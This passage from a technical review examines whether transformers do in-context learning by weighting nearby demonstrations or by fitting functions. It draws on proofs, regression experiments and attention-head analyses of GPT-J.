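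Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, prove that transformers can carry out this procedure. Their construction has three stages:

1. The first layers subtract the query from each demonstration's input and compute a weight that falls with distance.
2. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, build the powers of these differences that the polynomial needs.
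3. Attention layers run gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem, one step at a time. The number of steps only has to grow like $\log n$.

The squared error above the unavoidable noise again shrinks like $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, but $\alpha$ can now be any positive number. Values above 1 describe functions with one or more derivatives. The rate is minimax-optimal, so no method has a better worst-case rate over all functions of that smoothness. With three input dimensions and $\alpha = 3$, halving this error takes about 2.8 times as many demonstrations. The guarantee for averaging only covers $\alpha$ up to 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many.

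The network is also much smaller than the one for kernel regression. Its parameter count grows like $\log n$, and the number of training prompts it needs grows more slowly than $n$. The main proof uses linear attention, which fails badly on its own but works here because other layers supply the distances and weights. Softmax attention also works, with more layers.

Local polynomial regression combines the neighbourhood and function-fitting accounts. It uses distance to determine which demonstrations count, then predicts from a function fitted to them. Some of the weights on the outputs can be negative, so the prediction can fall outside the range of the shown outputs, as it does at the query 10. A transformer that extrapolates correctly might therefore rely mostly on nearby demonstrations.

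Ching and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on random smooth functions of three variables and tested it with 15 to 35 demonstrations. As the prompt grew longer, the transformer's error fell at about the same rate as that of a local cubic fit with a tuned bandwidth, but was always lower. The similar rate does not establish that the model fits local cubics. Its lower error suggests that it had also learned which functions were common in its training data, information the cubic fit did not have.

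### The distance from these proofs to language models

Several of these theorems prove that a network exists, or describe one with the lowest possible training loss, without showing that training finds it. This applies to the work on curved surfaces and local polynomials, and to Collins and colleagues' results on the window. The three analyses that follow gradient descent all concern a single attention layer in which the part that carries the labels is fixed in advance. They also assume an average over unlimited training data.

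Studying only one layer is a severe restriction, because that layer's inputs are the raw data, while later layers in a deep model compare representations that earlier layers have already changed. Collins and colleagues give this as the reason several layers are hard to analyse. Which examples count as near can differ from layer to layer, and a window that is optimal for the original inputs may not be optimal for any of the representations.

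All these proofs also assume that each input is a numerical vector placed in the same token as its output, so averaging the tokens of nearby demonstrations automatically averages their outputs. In text, an example sentence and its label are separate tokens, often many of them, and the model has to combine the two before it can use the sentence to retrieve the label. Sentences also don't come with coordinates in which closeness predicts the label. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric in-context learning with transformers* (Ching, Popescu and Smith, 2025), an early presentation of the local polynomial result, therefore limits its claims to tables with about ten numerical columns, where regression makes more sense than it does for word representations with thousands of coordinates.

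Finally, the models in these proofs are trained only on regression prompts, with a loss that directly measures their error in predicting the query's output. Language models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, where lists of input-output pairs are rare. None of the theorems shows that language-model training produces a neighbourhood average. Showing that requires measurements inside trained language models, such as Han and colleagues' comparison of attention with kernel regression.

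## Do transformers trained on numerical functions average neighbours or fit the function?

Numerical functions are a cleaner test than text because the experimenter knows the right output for every query and can work out what each account predicts. Most of this work follows a 2022 design by Garg and colleagues, who trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters to predict linear functions of 20 variables.

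### Linear functions of 20 variables

Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with least squares, the average output of the three nearest neighbours, and a crude estimate of the coefficients, the average of $y_i x_i$. Least squares makes no error with 20 or more demonstrations, because 20 equations determine 20 coefficients. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The two simpler baselines did far worse.

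The transformer also resembled least squares on shorter prompts. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, least squares can use only the part of the query that lies in directions the demonstrations cover. When the query changed slightly, the transformer's prediction changed almost exactly as the least-squares prediction would, and it was close to zero when the query was at right angles to every demonstration.

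A short calculation shows why such accuracy counts against local averaging. Suppose a model averages the outputs with positive weights $a_i$ that depend only on the inputs and sum to one. Since $y_i = w^\top x_i$, its error is $w^\top(\sum_i a_i x_i - x)$. Averaged over random coefficients and put on the same scale, the squared error is

$$\frac{1}{20}\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i x_i - x \Big\rVert^2.$$

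The weighted average of the inputs must therefore be very close to the query. To reach an error of 0.0006 by copying one output, the model would need a demonstration whose input is within about 0.11 of the query. Random inputs in 20 dimensions are typically 6.3 apart, so a prompt would need more than $10^{30}$ of them to have a good chance of including one within 0.11 of the query.

Averaging several demonstrations could do better if their inputs surrounded the query, but they can't in the test where all demonstration inputs share a pattern of signs. Any average of those inputs with positive weights has the same pattern. The query has the opposite sign in about half of its 20 coordinates, and in each of these the average is off by at least the coordinate's full size. This adds about 10 to the squared distance, so the error is at least 0.5 for any distance measure and bandwidth, compared with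 0.004 for the transformer.

Models trained on other kinds of function also adapted to them. When each function depended on only 3 of the 20 variables, the model's error after 10 demonstrations was 0.09, compared with 0.08 for Lasso, a regression method that favours coefficients of zero. The relevant variables changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not have identified them using a single learned distance measure.

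A transformer whose predictions match least squares may be computing something else. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, compare transformers with an ideal predictor that averages over all functions in the training distribution, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations. For Garg and colleagues' functions, this predictor gives the same answers as least squares. To tell the two apart, they trained a transformer on functions of 10 variables whose first coefficient was always 3 or −3. The transformer's errors nearly matched the ideal predictor's at every prompt length, and the coefficients implied by its answers nearly matched too. It had fitted a function to the demonstrations, using what it had learned in training about which functions were likely.

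### One step of gradient descent

The function-fitting account needs a procedure that a transformer could carry out in a single forward pass, and gradient descent is the usual candidate. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, write out the simplest version. Start with all coefficients at zero and measure the misfit to the demonstrations by

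$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction at the query is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w_1^\top x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

Linear attention computes exactly this sum if it scores each demonstration by $x_i^\top x$ and uses a multiple of $y_i$ as the content. As with least squares, some weights on the outputs can be negative, and here they need not sum to one.

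The running example, with demonstrations 0 → 1, 1 → 3 and 3 → 7, shows the difference. Giving each input a second feature, fixed at 1, allows for an intercept. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.25 then gives the line $0.92 + 2x$, which predicts 20.9 at the query 10, close to the correct 21. This prediction weights the three demonstration outputs by 0.08, 0.92 and 2.58. The learning rate happens to suit this prompt, and a rate of 0.1 would give only 8.4.

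In 20 dimensions, a single gradient descent step is much less accurate than the transformer. It is equivalent to the baseline that averages $y_i x_i$, and even with the best learning rate its error after 40 demonstrations is about 0.34, compared with the transformer's 0.0006. Repeated steps approach the least-squares solution, and a deep model could in principle take one or more per layer. But Naim and colleagues caution that their construction covers only one step and leaves out the softmax and normalisation used in practical transformers.

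### Gradient descent with a kernel

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extend the argument to softmax attention and to classification. Replacing the dot product $x_i^\top x$ in the gradient step with a Gaussian kernel gives a step of kernel gradient descent, which adjusts a curved function instead of a straight one. For inputs of length 1, softmax attention carries out such a step with a learning rate that depends on the prompt. If $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the demonstration's class and zeros elsewhere, the predicted class probabilities are

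$$\hat{p}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(c\,\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x/\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels. With a positive $c$, the most probable class is the one that wins a vote weighted by closeness, and $c$ only sets how confident the prediction is. For a single step from zero, kernel gradient descent and neighbourhood averaging are therefore the same computation. They would differ after a second step, because it corrects the errors left by the first and can give some labels negative weight.

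In the experiments, each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere divided into five regions around hidden centres, and the task was to predict the region of another point. The predictions of a trained softmax layer closely matched the formula, with a kernel width that suited the task. An ordinary kernel step with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate but less well calibrated, because it could not be more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones. Linear attention had trouble with small, densely filled regions. Even when the query coincided with a demonstration, many moderately close points of another class could outweigh that demonstration.

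Some of the trained layers attended to the most distant demonstrations and ruled out their labels, which is the opposite of averaging neighbours. These layers still used distance to classify, but they didn't copy labels from neighbours. The experiments support the neighbourhood account for one layer on a task where nearby points usually share a label. They don't support the claim that softmax attention fits functions in the sense of extrapolating from them, because the formula is a vote among labels.

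### Limits set by training

Functions of one variable are most informative when used to test extrapolation. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* reports experiments with over 30 small transformers, of 1 to 18 layers, trained on functions $f(x) = ax + b$. The larger models made almost no error on test functions from the training distribution. But every model had boundary values, a minimum and a maximum that its outputs stayed between whatever the prompt contained.

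For models trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, these values were close to 30 and −30, the largest and smallest outputs possible in training ($5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$). On the function $9x$, the largest model's predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed there. On $40x + 40$, where many outputs lie far outside this range, the predictions became erratic.

A neighbourhood average also has a limited range, set by the highest and lowest outputs in the prompt. For $40x + 40$, those outputs can exceed 200, and an average of them could too, but the trained model's predictions stayed below about 30. The larger models made almost no error on functions from the training distribution, although the correct output there is sometimes higher or lower than every output in the prompt. The models' predictions were therefore limited by the range covered in training rather than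 the range of outputs in the prompt.

The results for $9x$ also fit poorly with the Bayesian explanation. At $x = 3.3$, no training function exceeds $5 \times 3.3 + 5 = 21.5$, so no average over training functions can either. To follow $9x$ up to about 30, a model must therefore extrapolate somewhat beyond the functions seen in training.

The same paper tests neighbour averaging by computing the mean output of the three nearest neighbours. With inputs and coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, as in training, this average had a squared error of 0.03, while the 12-layer transformer's error rounded to zero. When the standard deviation of the coefficients rose to 10, the average's error was 4.01 and the transformer's was 73.5. The transformer was clearly better up to a standard deviation of 2, about equal at 3, and worse from 4 on. Averaging three neighbours cannot explain the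 transformer's errors at either end of this range.

The paper credits the three-neighbour idea to Catherine Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. Garg and colleagues describe that work as a hypothesis about copying from similar patterns, which differs from averaging three numbers. They used the three-neighbour average as a baseline and argued that their model did not work that way. Their paper is the safer source for the averaging rule, but not for the claim that transformers follow it.

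### Closeness to remembered sequences

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* offers a different account based on closeness, in which the neighbours are sequences from training instead of demonstrations in the prompt. The proposed process has three steps:

1. The model matches the first input to similar inputs from training and takes an output associated with them. This first guess is usually wrong.
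2. Each further demonstration rules out stored mappings that disagree with it, and the model interpolates between those that remain.
3. If the prompt lies beyond everything stored, the closest match is a boundary value or something near it.

Later experiments by Naim and colleagues provide some support. They trained a model on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply, even though the inputs were no larger in magnitude. In another test, they left a gap in the training coefficients and gradually moved the inputs of $1.5x + 1.5$ into values not covered in training. The predictions failed abruptly, although the function did not change.

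These failures show that the model depends on its training data, but not that it stores sequences and compares prompts with them. Storage is also a more plausible explanation here than in 20 dimensions. A linear function of one variable has two coefficients, so among 32 million training functions there is nearly always one almost identical to the test function. With 20 coefficients, even the best of 32 million would have left an error of 0.2. The storage explanation could still hold if the model combined stored functions, but a procedure that combines functions until they agree with every demonstration is hard to distinguish from function fitting. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown that its models work this way.

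### What should happen when all outputs grow tenfold

Naim and colleagues extend the tests to polynomials of degree 1 to 6. They trained a separate 12-layer model for each degree on up to 41 input-output pairs, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the test coefficients while leaving the inputs as they were. The table gives squared errors for straight lines:

| Predictor | Coefficients within ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
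|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

Multiplying the coefficients by ten multiplies every output by ten. If a neighbour average's weights depend only on the inputs, its predictions and errors also grow tenfold, so its squared error should grow about a hundredfold. Squared error grew 120-fold for Nadaraya–Watson regression, and 115-fold and 105-fold for the two versions of kernel ridge regression. Random variation in the test functions accounts for the differences. The transformer's squared error grew about three-million-fold, and had already grown more than 4,000-fold when the range of the coefficients doubled.

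With coefficients up to ±10, the transformer did worse than the crudest average, the plain mean of the shown outputs. For a line with slope $b$, that mean misses by $b$ times the distance between the query and the mean input, so its expected squared error is about 12, compared with the transformer's 27.

The other degrees followed much the same pattern, with errors below 0.001 in the training range and between 27 and 38 at ±10. The problem also appeared for curved functions of 10 variables. Multiplying all outputs by ten raised the error relative to output size from 0.23 to 0.79, although scaling should leave this relative error unchanged.

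A more direct test kept the functions the same and multiplied every output in the prompt by a constant. Under both least squares and the neighbourhood account, the predictions should grow by the same factor, but the transformer's predictions grew by much less. So neither account describes what these models do outside their training range. The behaviour is closer to task recognition, in which a model can handle a rescaled task only if it learned that task in training.

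### Why the predictions fail

Naim and colleagues propose two causes, one at the output of the network and one in its attention layers. The first is normalisation. Just before the transformer reads off its prediction, it rescales its final list of numbers $z$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries of $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The squared entries of $z - \mu$ sum to $dv$, so the fraction has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, however large $z$ is. The prediction is a continuous function of this bounded list, so it is also bounded.

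This proves that a limit exists but doesn't determine its value. The suggestion that models memorise the largest output from training fits the values near ±30, but not all the later results. In one set of models trained on lines with outputs between −2 and 2, predictions settled at −0.39 for very large positive queries and at 0.15 for very large negative ones. For the functions of 10 variables, the limit depended on the direction in which the query moved away.

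To test whether normalisation hid a correct answer, the researchers trained a model without the final normalisation. Its output had no fixed bound, and its error within the training range was even lower, at 0.0000044. At ±10, however, its error was 36, higher than the original model's. Normalisation explains why boundary values exist, but removing it does not let the model fit larger functions.

The second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. If one of $n$ tokens has a score at least $\Delta$ higher than all the others, its attention weight is at least $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta})$, which quickly approaches 1 as $\Delta$ grows. Naim and colleagues measured this concentration with $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. This quantity equals $n$ when attention is uniform and 1 when one token receives all of it. In the first layer, it fell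 to about 1.8 for queries drawn from a range nine times as wide as in training.

Attention can concentrate in this way without picking out the nearest neighbour. The same paper analyses a single layer mathematically and finds that, as the query grows, some heads attend to the query itself and others to the largest or smallest number in the prompt. *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model that had to decide whether every number in a list was positive. A value of 70 received nearly all the attention, and the model's answer for the whole list was based on that value. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a slower-growing function reduced errors on both this task and linear functions.

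The evidence that concentration causes the failure on larger coefficients is weak. The attention measurements used queries outside the training range, but the errors in the table occurred with inputs inside it. Dividing the attention scores by a constant, which spreads the weights more evenly, did not restore accuracy, even when the model was trained with this change from the start. A model with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, had an error of 29.7 at ±10.

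The strongest evidence against both explanations comes from a network without attention or normalisation. It encoded each demonstration separately, averaged the encodings and predicted from that average and the query. Its error rose from 0.00007 to 42, so the failure isn't specific to transformers. A simpler explanation is that training optimises accuracy on the functions it includes and leaves the network's behaviour on others largely undetermined.

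Results from different training ranges support this view. A model trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at ±5 and 1.61 at ±10. Training on values between −10 and 10 reduced the error at ±10 to 0.49, but the error at ±1 was 0.13, far above the original model's. The same training procedure failed altogether with a range of ±100. A hybrid model used a transformer to compute features of the inputs, then found the exact solution to a ridge regression. Its error stayed at or below 0.08 throughout because its predictions scale with the outputs by design.

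### Could the neighbourhood account hold inside the training range?

A defender of the neighbourhood account can reply that tests outside the training range do not count against it, because a model might average neighbours on familiar prompts and do something else on unfamiliar ones. The comparison with Nadaraya–Watson regression is also somewhat unfair, because Naim and colleagues fixed the bandwidth in advance instead of tuning it for accuracy.

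Tuning would help, but not enough. If the query lies between two demonstrations on a straight line, a suitable average of their outputs is exactly right. If it lies beyond all of them, every average with positive weights misses by at least the slope times the distance to the nearest input. With $n$ demonstrations, the query is the highest or lowest of the $n + 1$ inputs with probability $2/(n+1)$. For inputs and slopes between −1 and 1, the average squared error is then at least

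$$\frac{16}{3(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

This averages about 0.006 over prompts with 2 to 40 demonstrations, as in the experiment. The transformer's error was 0.000009, more than 600 times smaller. Inside its training range, the model is therefore too accurate to be averaging the shown outputs, whatever the distance measure or bandwidth. Its errors outside that range are too large for averaging to explain.

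Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel comes close to the transformer in the training range, with an error of 0.000022, so the result does not exclude kernel methods in general. This method predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of demonstrations, $k(x)$ those between the query and each demonstration, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty. The matrix inverse can make some weights negative, unlike in Nadaraya–Watson regression. With a polynomial kernel, the method is equivalent to ridge regression on powers of the input, and distant demonstrations can count for more than near ones. It belongs with the function-fitting account, although it uses a kernel.

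The model may also fit a function using only the demonstrations near the query. On noiseless data from a polynomial, a fit of the right degree to a few nearby demonstrations gives the same answer as a fit to all of them, so accuracy on these prompts can't be used to distinguish the two. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* includes a map of the last layer's attention, in which one head spread its weight almost evenly over everything except the first two tokens. This suggests that the model used the whole prompt, but earlier layers may already have combined the demonstrations, so nearly equal weights in the last layer don't establish that all the demonstrations counted equally.

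### Attention as a builder of polynomial features

Fitting a curve requires features such as $x^2$ and $x^3$, which a prompt does not contain. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how attention can compute them. The early layers in its construction replace softmax with $\max(0, s)$, which turns negative scores into zero. An attention score is a product of two quantities, so suitable weights can multiply chosen entries of the prompt. Repeating this computes the powers $v(x) = (1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d)$ exactly for every input.

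A final layer of linear attention then approximates least squares on these features:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,v(x_i)^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1} v(x).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$ over the distribution of training inputs, and its inverse is part of the layer's fixed weights. Exact least squares would instead use the average over the demonstrations in the prompt. That average approaches $\Sigma$ as the prompt grows, and the squared error shrinks like $1/n$ when the target function is exactly a polynomial.

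For straight lines with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula is the mean of the outputs plus $3x$ times the mean of $x_i y_i$. Its predictions scale in proportion to the outputs, so the construction would pass the test that the trained transformers failed. But if the inputs are spread between −2 and 2, the mean of $x_i^2$ quadruples and the estimated slope becomes four times too steep, because the factor 3 is right only for the original range. A network can therefore use a fitting formula and still depend on its training distribution.

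The same method works with splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces. Each spline feature is zero outside a small interval, so distant demonstrations have little influence on the fit. The intervals stay fixed instead of moving with the query, but the method again combines the neighbourhood and function-fitting accounts.

Hsu and colleagues trained networks of this design on polynomials of degree 4 and found that the error fell with longer prompts and more training data, as their theory predicts. A softmax transformer reached similar errors, but it may have built different features, since different procedures can be equally accurate. The construction is much less accurate than the best trained models on simple functions. For straight lines with 40 demonstrations, the formula has a squared error of about 0.013, more than a thousand times that of the 12-layer transformer. If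 that model fits its prompts in this way, it must correct the first estimate in later layers.

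## Does attention in a language model act as a similarity weighting over its examples?

Han and colleagues argued for the neighbourhood account in language models using a theorem about ideal prediction of text and experiments on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their 2023 preprint proposes that language models can simulate kernel regression on the demonstrations. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), makes a weaker claim, offering kernel regression only as a "perspective" on the models' behaviour.

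### Text as a mixture of hidden Markov models

The theorem models text using hidden Markov models, which generate text from a chain of states that the reader does not see. Each state emits a token at random, and the process then moves at random to another state. Han and colleagues treat the training text as a mixture of such processes, one per task, each with its own starting state. A film-review task might start in a state that leads to an opinion followed by "positive" or "negative". All the demonstrations in a prompt come from one task, and a delimiter such as a line break marks where the process starts again.

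For a text $x$, let $T_x$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $s$, emits $x$ and ends in state $s'$. Let $v(x)$ be the list of the matrix's $d^2$ entries, where $d$ is the number of hidden states. For a given task, the probability of each label after $x$ is a linear function of $v(x)$. The proof omits the step of dividing each matrix by the probability of its text.

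A linear function can be recovered by averaging. Let $y_i$ be a list with a 1 for the shown label and zeros elsewhere. Its expected value is $B\,v(x_i)$ for some matrix $B$ that depends on the task. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$, then as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,v(x_i)^\top \to B\,\Sigma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\underbrace{v(x_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}v(x)}_{K(x,\,x_i)} \to B\,v(x).$$

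The sum of the shown labels, weighted by the kernel $K$, converges to the correct label probabilities at the query. The theorem divides by the sum of the kernel values, while the proof divides by $n$. The two versions agree for long prompts because dividing each matrix by the probability of its text also makes the kernel values average one.

Han and colleagues compare this sum with Bayesian prediction, the best prediction available to someone who knows every training process and infers from the prompt which one is at work. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the difference is at most about

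$$\eta^2\epsilon_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible tokens. In the first term, $\eta$ bounds the length of $v(x)$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ measures how far $\Sigma^{-1}$ for the task differs from $\Sigma^{-1}$ for the training text as a whole. This term does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate. Han and colleagues connect it with the finding that demonstrations unlike the training text lower accuracy. The second term is random error from having only $n$ demonstrations. The theorem describes it as smaller than the square root shown here, but the proof supports only an error of the same order.

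The random error is also larger than the formula implies. If the entries of $v(x)$ vary freely, the squared kernel value averages $d^2$, so the error is of order $d/\sqrt{n}$. With $d = 20$ hidden states and $n = 32$ demonstrations, the error is about 3.5, although the quantity being estimated is a probability between 0 and 1.

### Why the theorem does not establish averaging over neighbours

The kernel is an inner product corrected by an inverse covariance (strictly, an inverse matrix of second moments), and it need not favour near demonstrations. In the simplest linear case, $v(x) = (1, x)$ with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it equals $1 + 3xx'$. For the query 0.5, it compares with a Gaussian kernel as follows:

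| Input of the demonstration | Kernel from the theorem | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

One weight is negative, and the demonstration at 1 has a larger weight than the one that matches the query exactly. The kernel also has no bandwidth that narrows as the prompt grows, because $\Sigma$ comes from the training text and is the same for 10 demonstrations or 10,000. Hsu and colleagues use the same formula to approximate least squares, with powers of the input instead of $v(x)$, so it belongs with function fitting.

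The formula lacks the exponential used in softmax attention, so it is closer to linear attention, which can give negative weights and has no adjustable bandwidth. Han and colleagues treat the missing exponential as a minor difference and attribute it to the kernel trick.

The proof is also compatible with task recognition. Its first step shows that, if the training tasks differ enough, Bayesian prediction settles on the one that produced the demonstrations and then answers from that task's known probabilities. The chance of settling on the wrong task shrinks exponentially with $n$, while the random error of the kernel sum shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bayesian prediction and the kernel sum can therefore differ widely on the short prompts people use in practice. They are guaranteed to agree in the limit only if $\Sigma$ is the same for the task as for the training text. Any other method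 that converges on the right probabilities would satisfy a similar theorem.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, start from a different model of the prompt and conclude that a perfectly trained language model performs Bayesian model averaging. In its standard form, such a predictor computes

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\,P(y \mid x, \theta),$$

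where $\theta$ runs over possible tasks. Here the weights belong to tasks instead of demonstrations. Bayesian inference can also produce weights on demonstrations. If the prior over functions is Gaussian and the noise is too, the best prediction is the kernel ridge formula. Whether near demonstrations count for more depends on the prior.

Han and colleagues argue for the kernel form on practical grounds. Computing the Bayesian prediction directly takes about $2n$ matrix multiplications in sequence, too many for a network with a fixed number of layers, whereas a single attention layer can carry out a kernel regression once earlier layers have computed the features. However, the process that generates the text restarts after every demonstration, so a network could also score each demonstration under each task in parallel and add up the log-probabilities, which means that its fixed depth does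 not rule out task recognition.

### Rebuilding GPT-J's answers from one head

The experiments test a looser prediction than the theorem's, that GPT-J averages the demonstrations' labels, weighted by its attention. They do not use the theorem's kernel because the hidden states behind real text are unknown. The main test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. When GPT-J was about to predict the query's label, its attention concentrated on the last few tokens of the query, the first tokens of the prompt, and the label tokens of the demonstrations.

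Attention to the labels is a precondition for averaging them. To see whether the average would give the right answers, Han and colleagues took each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads in turn (28 layers of 16) and proceeded as follows:

1. For each demonstration, they took the highest attention weight on any of its tokens, including the label.
2. They averaged the shown labels with these weights.
3. They compared the label with the highest average with GPT-J's own answer and with the correct one.

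On SST-2, the best head's weighted vote agreed with GPT-J in 89.2% of cases and with the correct label in 86.4%. Heads with high agreement were concentrated in a few middle layers, which fits the idea that earlier layers prepare the features and later ones pass on the result.

The next table gives the percentage results for six tasks. "Best head" means the head with the highest agreement on that task, and "one head" means the single head with the highest average agreement over all six.

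| Task | Agreement with GPT-J, best head | Agreement with GPT-J, one head | Accuracy of GPT-J | Accuracy, best head | Accuracy, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 80.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Tweets (hate) | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
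| Tweets (irony) | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 44.6 |
| Tweets (offensive) | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 46.2 |

Kernel regression using similarities from two standard sentence encoders, which map sentences with related meanings to nearby vectors, had accuracies of 50.3% and 52.3% on SST-2, close to guessing. If GPT-J does weight demonstrations by similarity, it must use a measure much better suited to the task than general closeness in meaning.

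In one test of what this similarity measure might be, Han and colleagues gave GPT-J each text alone and recorded its next-token probabilities. They defined the similarity of two texts as the dot product of these probabilities and correlated it with attention. The correlations were modest, but highest in roughly the same heads whose votes matched GPT-J's answers. These heads therefore tend to attend to demonstrations for which GPT-J predicts similar next words.

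The other test used probes, which are simple regressions fitted to recover information from a model's internal vectors. In attention, a token's key vector determines how well the token matches the query, and its value vector is the content the head passes on. The probes could recover the label from value vectors and the model's prediction for the demonstration text from key vectors. They generally worked best where attention was highest, at or near the label. The information a kernel regression needs is therefore present in the right places, but this doesn't show that GPT-J uses it for that purpose.

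### How much the match proves

Choosing the best of 448 heads inflates the measured agreement with the model, but not by enough to explain the SST-2 result. If every head guessed at random between two labels on 1,000 prompts, the best head would agree with the model about 55% of the time.

A shared bias towards the more common label is a bigger problem than chance agreement. Five of the six tasks have only two labels. If GPT-J leans towards whichever label is more common in the prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly will vote for the same label without comparing any texts. The tweet tasks are the most vulnerable to this problem, because agreement reaches 77% while GPT-J's accuracy is barely above 50%. Comparing each head with a plain majority vote of the shown labels would distinguish this bias from similarity weighting, but the tables do not include that baseline.

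The figures for MNLI, which has three labels, can't all be right if they describe the same heads on the same prompts. If a head is correct 97.4% of the time and the model 38.3% of the time, they can agree in at most 38.3% + 2.6% = 40.9% of cases, but the reported agreement is 62.8%. For the single head chosen across tasks, the limit is 57.5% and the reported agreement is 62.2%. Several other numbers also look doubtful. GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 is 89.6% in the text but 80.5% in the table. The figure of 86.4% for SST-2 is the best head's accuracy in the text but its agreement with GPT-J in the table. The head results for hateful and offensive tweets are identical in all four columns. The SST-2 result is strong enough to hold despite some of these errors, but the results for the other tasks add little support.

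Even perfect agreement would not establish the direction of causation. GPT-J may already represent the query as positive by layer 17, where the best head is. A head that then attends to the labels of positive reviews would reproduce the model's answer whether or not that answer depended on the head.

### Switching heads off

An intervention changes part of a model while it runs to measure the effect on the model's answer. If GPT-J gave the same answers after its best head's output was replaced with a constant, that head would only reflect an answer computed elsewhere in the model. A test of similarity weighting would have to change which labels the heads attend to, without changing the labels, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

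Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, replaced the labels of five datasets with "foo" and "bar" so that GPT-J and Llama-7B could not rely on the labels' usual meaning. In each model they found six attention heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". Setting the six heads for the correct label to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

The heads are clearly important for producing those labels. But when "bar" was correct, removing the "foo" heads raised GPT-J's accuracy from 94.1% to 99.9%, which suggests that the removal mostly stopped the model from outputting "foo". It did not test whether the heads compare texts. Yu and Ananiadou argue that the heads do compare texts, because attention moved from the "foo" labels to the "bar" labels when the correct answer changed from "foo" to "bar". But in their main prompts, the two demonstrations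 with the correct label always came last. Changing the correct answer also changed which label was most recent, so a head that attends to recent labels would show the same shift.

Blocking attention gives a better idea of how much information passes through the demonstration labels. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) blocked all attention from the query's final token to these labels in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy over six datasets fell from 68.6% to 58.3%, while random cuts of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy without any demonstrations was 50.7%, so a little over half of their benefit depended on the direct connection to the labels, and the rest came through other routes.

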